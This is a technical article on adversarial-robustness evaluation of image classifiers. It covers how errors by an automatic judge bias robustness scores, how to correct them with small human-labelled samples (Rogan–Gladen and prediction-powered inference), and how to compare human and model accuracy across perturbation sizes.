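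Three embeddings spaced evenly around a unit circle show why the first and second candidates fail the fourth property, which requires a value of 1 here. Any two of the embeddings have a cosine similarity of −0.5, so the first candidate gives (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and the second gives the square root of that, about 0.87. The smallest ball containing all three has radius 1, so the candidate that uses this radius satisfies the property.

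These are sensible properties for a measure of spread, but none of them involves a correct label. A network that gives every picture the same embedding gets a perfect 0, while one whose embedding moves because a blur has erased the object gets a worse score, even though it responded correctly. The second property can even be harmful in a measure of content, because adding an alteration that destroys the object can make the model look less robust but never more robust.

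Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on altered images falls roughly in a straight line as DivergenceRadius grows. They scored accuracy against the original labels, so this result also depends on the alterations having preserved the content. The five properties can help a tester choose between formulas for spread, but they can't replace any of the seven requirements.

### How a judge's errors change the score

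Suppose a model labels 1,000 images correctly and an attack then changes its answer on A of them. A share q of those A images no longer show their original class. The judge misses a share α of the changed images and wrongly rejects a share β of the valid ones. The tester counts a failure whenever the judge accepts an image, so on average

counted failures = A[(1 − q)(1 − β) + qα],

true failures = A(1 − q).

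Let A be 300 and q be 0.25. The attack has changed the content of 75 images and left 225 valid, so the true robust accuracy is 77.5%. Without a judge, the tester would report 70%. Two different judges would give these results:

| Judge | Valid images counted as failures | Changed images counted as failures | Reported robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 202.5 | 15 | 78.25% |
| α = 0.05, β = 0.3 | 157.5 | 3.75 | 83.9% |

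The second judge detects nearly every changed image, yet the robustness score based on it is much less accurate. There are three times as many valid images as changed ones, so wrongly rejecting valid images adds more error to the score than missing changed ones.

The first judge comes close because its errors nearly cancel, with 22.5 real failures dropped and 15 false ones added. They cancel exactly when q equals β/(α + β), which is one third for this judge. The judge overstates the model's robustness when q is below that value and understates it when q is above.

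The same judge can therefore be accurate for one model and misleading for another. If 400 attacks succeed on a weaker model, and only 5% of them do so by changing the content, its true robust accuracy is 62%, but the first judge would score it at 65.4%. The measured gap between the two models would then be less than 13 points, although the true gap is 15.5.

These figures include the rejected images in the total of 1,000. If the tester removes them, as Bartoldson and colleagues did, the first model's true score is 700 out of 925, or 75.7%. Anyone who publishes a score should state whether the total includes rejected images.

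### Correcting the score with a small human sample

The tester knows p, the share of successful attacks that the judge rejects. It consists of changed images correctly rejected and valid images wrongly rejected, so p = q(1 − α) + (1 − q)β. Rearranging gives

q = (p − β)/(1 − α − β).

The first judge rejects 27.5% of the 300 images, and correcting for its errors gives (0.275 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.25, the true share. The second rejects 46.25%, and the same correction gives (0.4625 − 0.3)/0.65 = 0.25. To estimate α and β, the tester has people label a sample of the attacked images and compares their answers with the judge's.

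This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and is also used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language models that grade answers. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) add a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in p, α and β together. In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 human labels, their 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the usual interval around the uncorrected score almost never did.

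*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar, covering 65,704 pairs. People checked 164 pairs, and the model had correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The correction uses these two rates.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the judge's average error without estimating α and β separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the judge's average over a large unlabelled set and subtract its average error on a small labelled one. Write f for the judge's verdict (1 for "changed", 0 for "valid") and y for the human verdict. With N unlabelled and n labelled images, the estimate is

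q̂ = (average of f over the N images) − (average of f − y over the n images),

with a 95% interval of

q̂ ± 1.96 √(σ²(f − y)/n + σ²(f)/N),

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. If the judge rejects 27.5% of the unlabelled images, and rejects 29 of 100 labelled images where people reject 26, the estimate is 27.5% − 3%, or 24.5%.

When a judge is poor, this interval can be wider than the one from human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes that by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight λ, chosen to make the interval as narrow as possible. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased.

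To see what a judge contributes, scale the example up to 10,000 test images and 3,000 successful attacks, and let people label 100 of the 3,000 at random. The formulas give these approximate 95% margins on robust accuracy, in percentage points:

| Method | α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | α = 0.05, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.5 | ±2.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±2.8 | ±3.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.1 | ±2.6 |
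| The same with the best λ | ±1.9 | ±2.1 |

Even in the best case, the first judge is worth only about 80 extra human labels, which would cost $19. A tester checking a single finished attack may do better to skip the judge and pay for more labels. Lee and colleagues found a similar result for language when they examined seven judges on a collection of human votes between chatbots. None of the judges gave a more precise corrected estimate than the same number of human labels used directly.

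### Why the correction can fail

The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if q differs between the labelled sample and the test, as long as α and β stay the same. This would seem to let a tester estimate α and β once and reuse them for every model. Lee and colleagues show that ordinary prediction-powered inference becomes biased when q differs, because it needs both sets to come from the same distribution.

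The divisor 1 − α − β, known as Youden's J, determines how much an error in p grows in q. An error of one point in p becomes about 1.4 points in q if J is 0.7, but ten points if J is 0.1. In a case study in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), one judge of answers to biology questions had a J of 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for another. In the same study, a comparison that used one set of error rates for two models confidently ranked the better one as the worse.

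The same problem arises with attacked images, because perturbations against a robust network look different from those against an ordinary one. Suppose α and β are 0.2 and 0.1 on the calibration images, but attacks on a new model raise β to 0.3. With A at 300 and q at 0.25, the judge rejects 42.5% of the images. The true score is 77.5%, but the uncorrected score is 82.75%, and the correction raises it to 83.9%, which is further from the truth. Each tested model therefore needs its own human sample, at least until the rates prove stable across several samples.

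The correction fails if the attacker adapts to the judge. Suppose the search keeps only images that fool the model and that the judge accepts. Then p is 0, and with the old error rates the formula gives q = −0.1/0.7, or about −14%, which is impossible. A tester who rounds this up to zero will count every successful attack as a real model failure. If people would reject half of 300 such images, the tester reports a robustness score of 70% when the true score is 85%.

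The tester needs people to label a fresh random sample of the new attack's final images. A larger sample of the old images can't help, because the judge behaves differently on the images the attacker has moved to. The judge gives all of the new attack's final images the same verdict, so the estimate depends entirely on the human labels.

### Discarding invalid images flatters the model

When an attack produces an invalid image, even a perfect judge can only rule out that particular perturbation. Another perturbation within the limit might have fooled the model and kept the content, but the attack stopped searching once it had succeeded.

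The 77.5% in the example is correct only if the model would have withstood every valid perturbation of the 75 discarded images. If an attack restricted to valid perturbations would have succeeded on 40 of those images, the robust accuracy is 73.5%. Based on this attack and the human labels, it could be anywhere from 70% to 77.5%. For Bartoldson's model, the corresponding range is 73.7% to 81.0% of all 10,000 images.

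Research on text suggests that some discarded attacks have valid replacements. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) examined attacks that replace words and found that many of the altered sentences no longer meant the same thing. It then tightened an attack's automatic checks to match human judgment and applied them at every step of the search. The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, but some attacks still succeeded, and people rated their altered sentences as closer in meaning to the originals.

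For images, the tester can rerun the attack on only the discarded cases, with a penalty for changes that a judge rejects, and have people label the resulting images. Relabelling 75 images costs $18 a round. Each valid success lowers the upper end of the range. Finding none is weaker evidence, because the penalty may also have excluded valid images.

### A separate test for invariance errors

A standard attack doesn't test for invariance errors, so the model may still make them on the 700 images where the attack failed. If people could change the content of 35 of these images within the same limit without changing the model's answer, the score would omit 35 further errors.

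The gap also affects the check on the judge. When α is estimated from successful attacks, it covers only content changes that the tested model responded to. A judge that tends to miss the same changes as the model could have a low α on those images and still miss most of the changes the model did not respond to.

The test needs images altered to show a new class. People label them, and the score is the share to which the model gives the new label. The attack that Jacobsen and colleagues built for digits doesn't use the tested model, so one labelled set can be used to test every model and judge. The score should be reported alongside robust accuracy, not averaged with it, because Tramèr and colleagues found that training can improve one while making the other worse.

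### Comparing people and models at every size of perturbation

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, wants to drop the fixed limit and allow perturbations of any size or kind, including rotation and blur. Borji counts errors as the reference-classifier definition does, with the labelling oracle as the reference, so perturbations that change the correct label don't count. The tester plots the accuracy of both the model and people against the size of the change. Both curves fall as the change grows, and comparing them shows where the model fails but people still succeed.

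Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, carried out such a comparison for 14 kinds of image corruption with 7,718 participants. Their horizontal axis runs from 0, an untouched image, to 1, where all visual information is gone. They summarise the two curves with

HMRI = 1 − (average lead of people over the model)/(average human accuracy),

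where the lead counts as zero wherever the model is ahead. Suppose people average 80% over the whole range, lead the model by 20 points over half of it and are level elsewhere. The average lead is 10 points and the index is 1 − 0.1/0.8 = 0.875. A second index measures how far the model is ahead where it beats people.

Under one common type of noise, none of the 21 models reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy. The best three did better than people only beyond 0.85 on the scale, where little of the picture remains. People saw each image for only a fifth of a second and might have done better with more time.

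Shen and colleagues also found that four types of noise affected people almost identically, as did five types of blur, so collecting one set of human answers for each group could save money. The models reacted differently to the different noises, so they still need a separate test for each.

These curves avoid the arbitrary choice of ε and show the perturbation size at which people begin to lose the content. But they are averages over random corruptions, so they don't identify which images lost their label. Xu and colleagues point out that two observers with the same accuracy may fail on different images. An attack also produces different images for each model, so a human curve measured on one model's attacked images may not apply to another's.

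Scionis and colleagues compared 20 CIFAR-10 models under adversarial attack and found that changing the ℓ2 limit on the perturbation moved 17 of them by at least five places in the AutoAttack ranking. They therefore rank models by the area under the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size, divided by the area under a "defense frontier". The frontier records, for each image, the largest perturbation that any model in the pool withstood.

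The ranking has no human curve, and it counts the area up to the point where the frontier reaches zero accuracy. At large sizes, some perturbations will have changed the image's content, so a model that keeps its old answer makes an invariance error but still gains area. The area should stop where people stop giving the original label. Finding that point for one model, with 100 attacked images at each of ten sizes, would require people to label 1,000 images and cost about $240.
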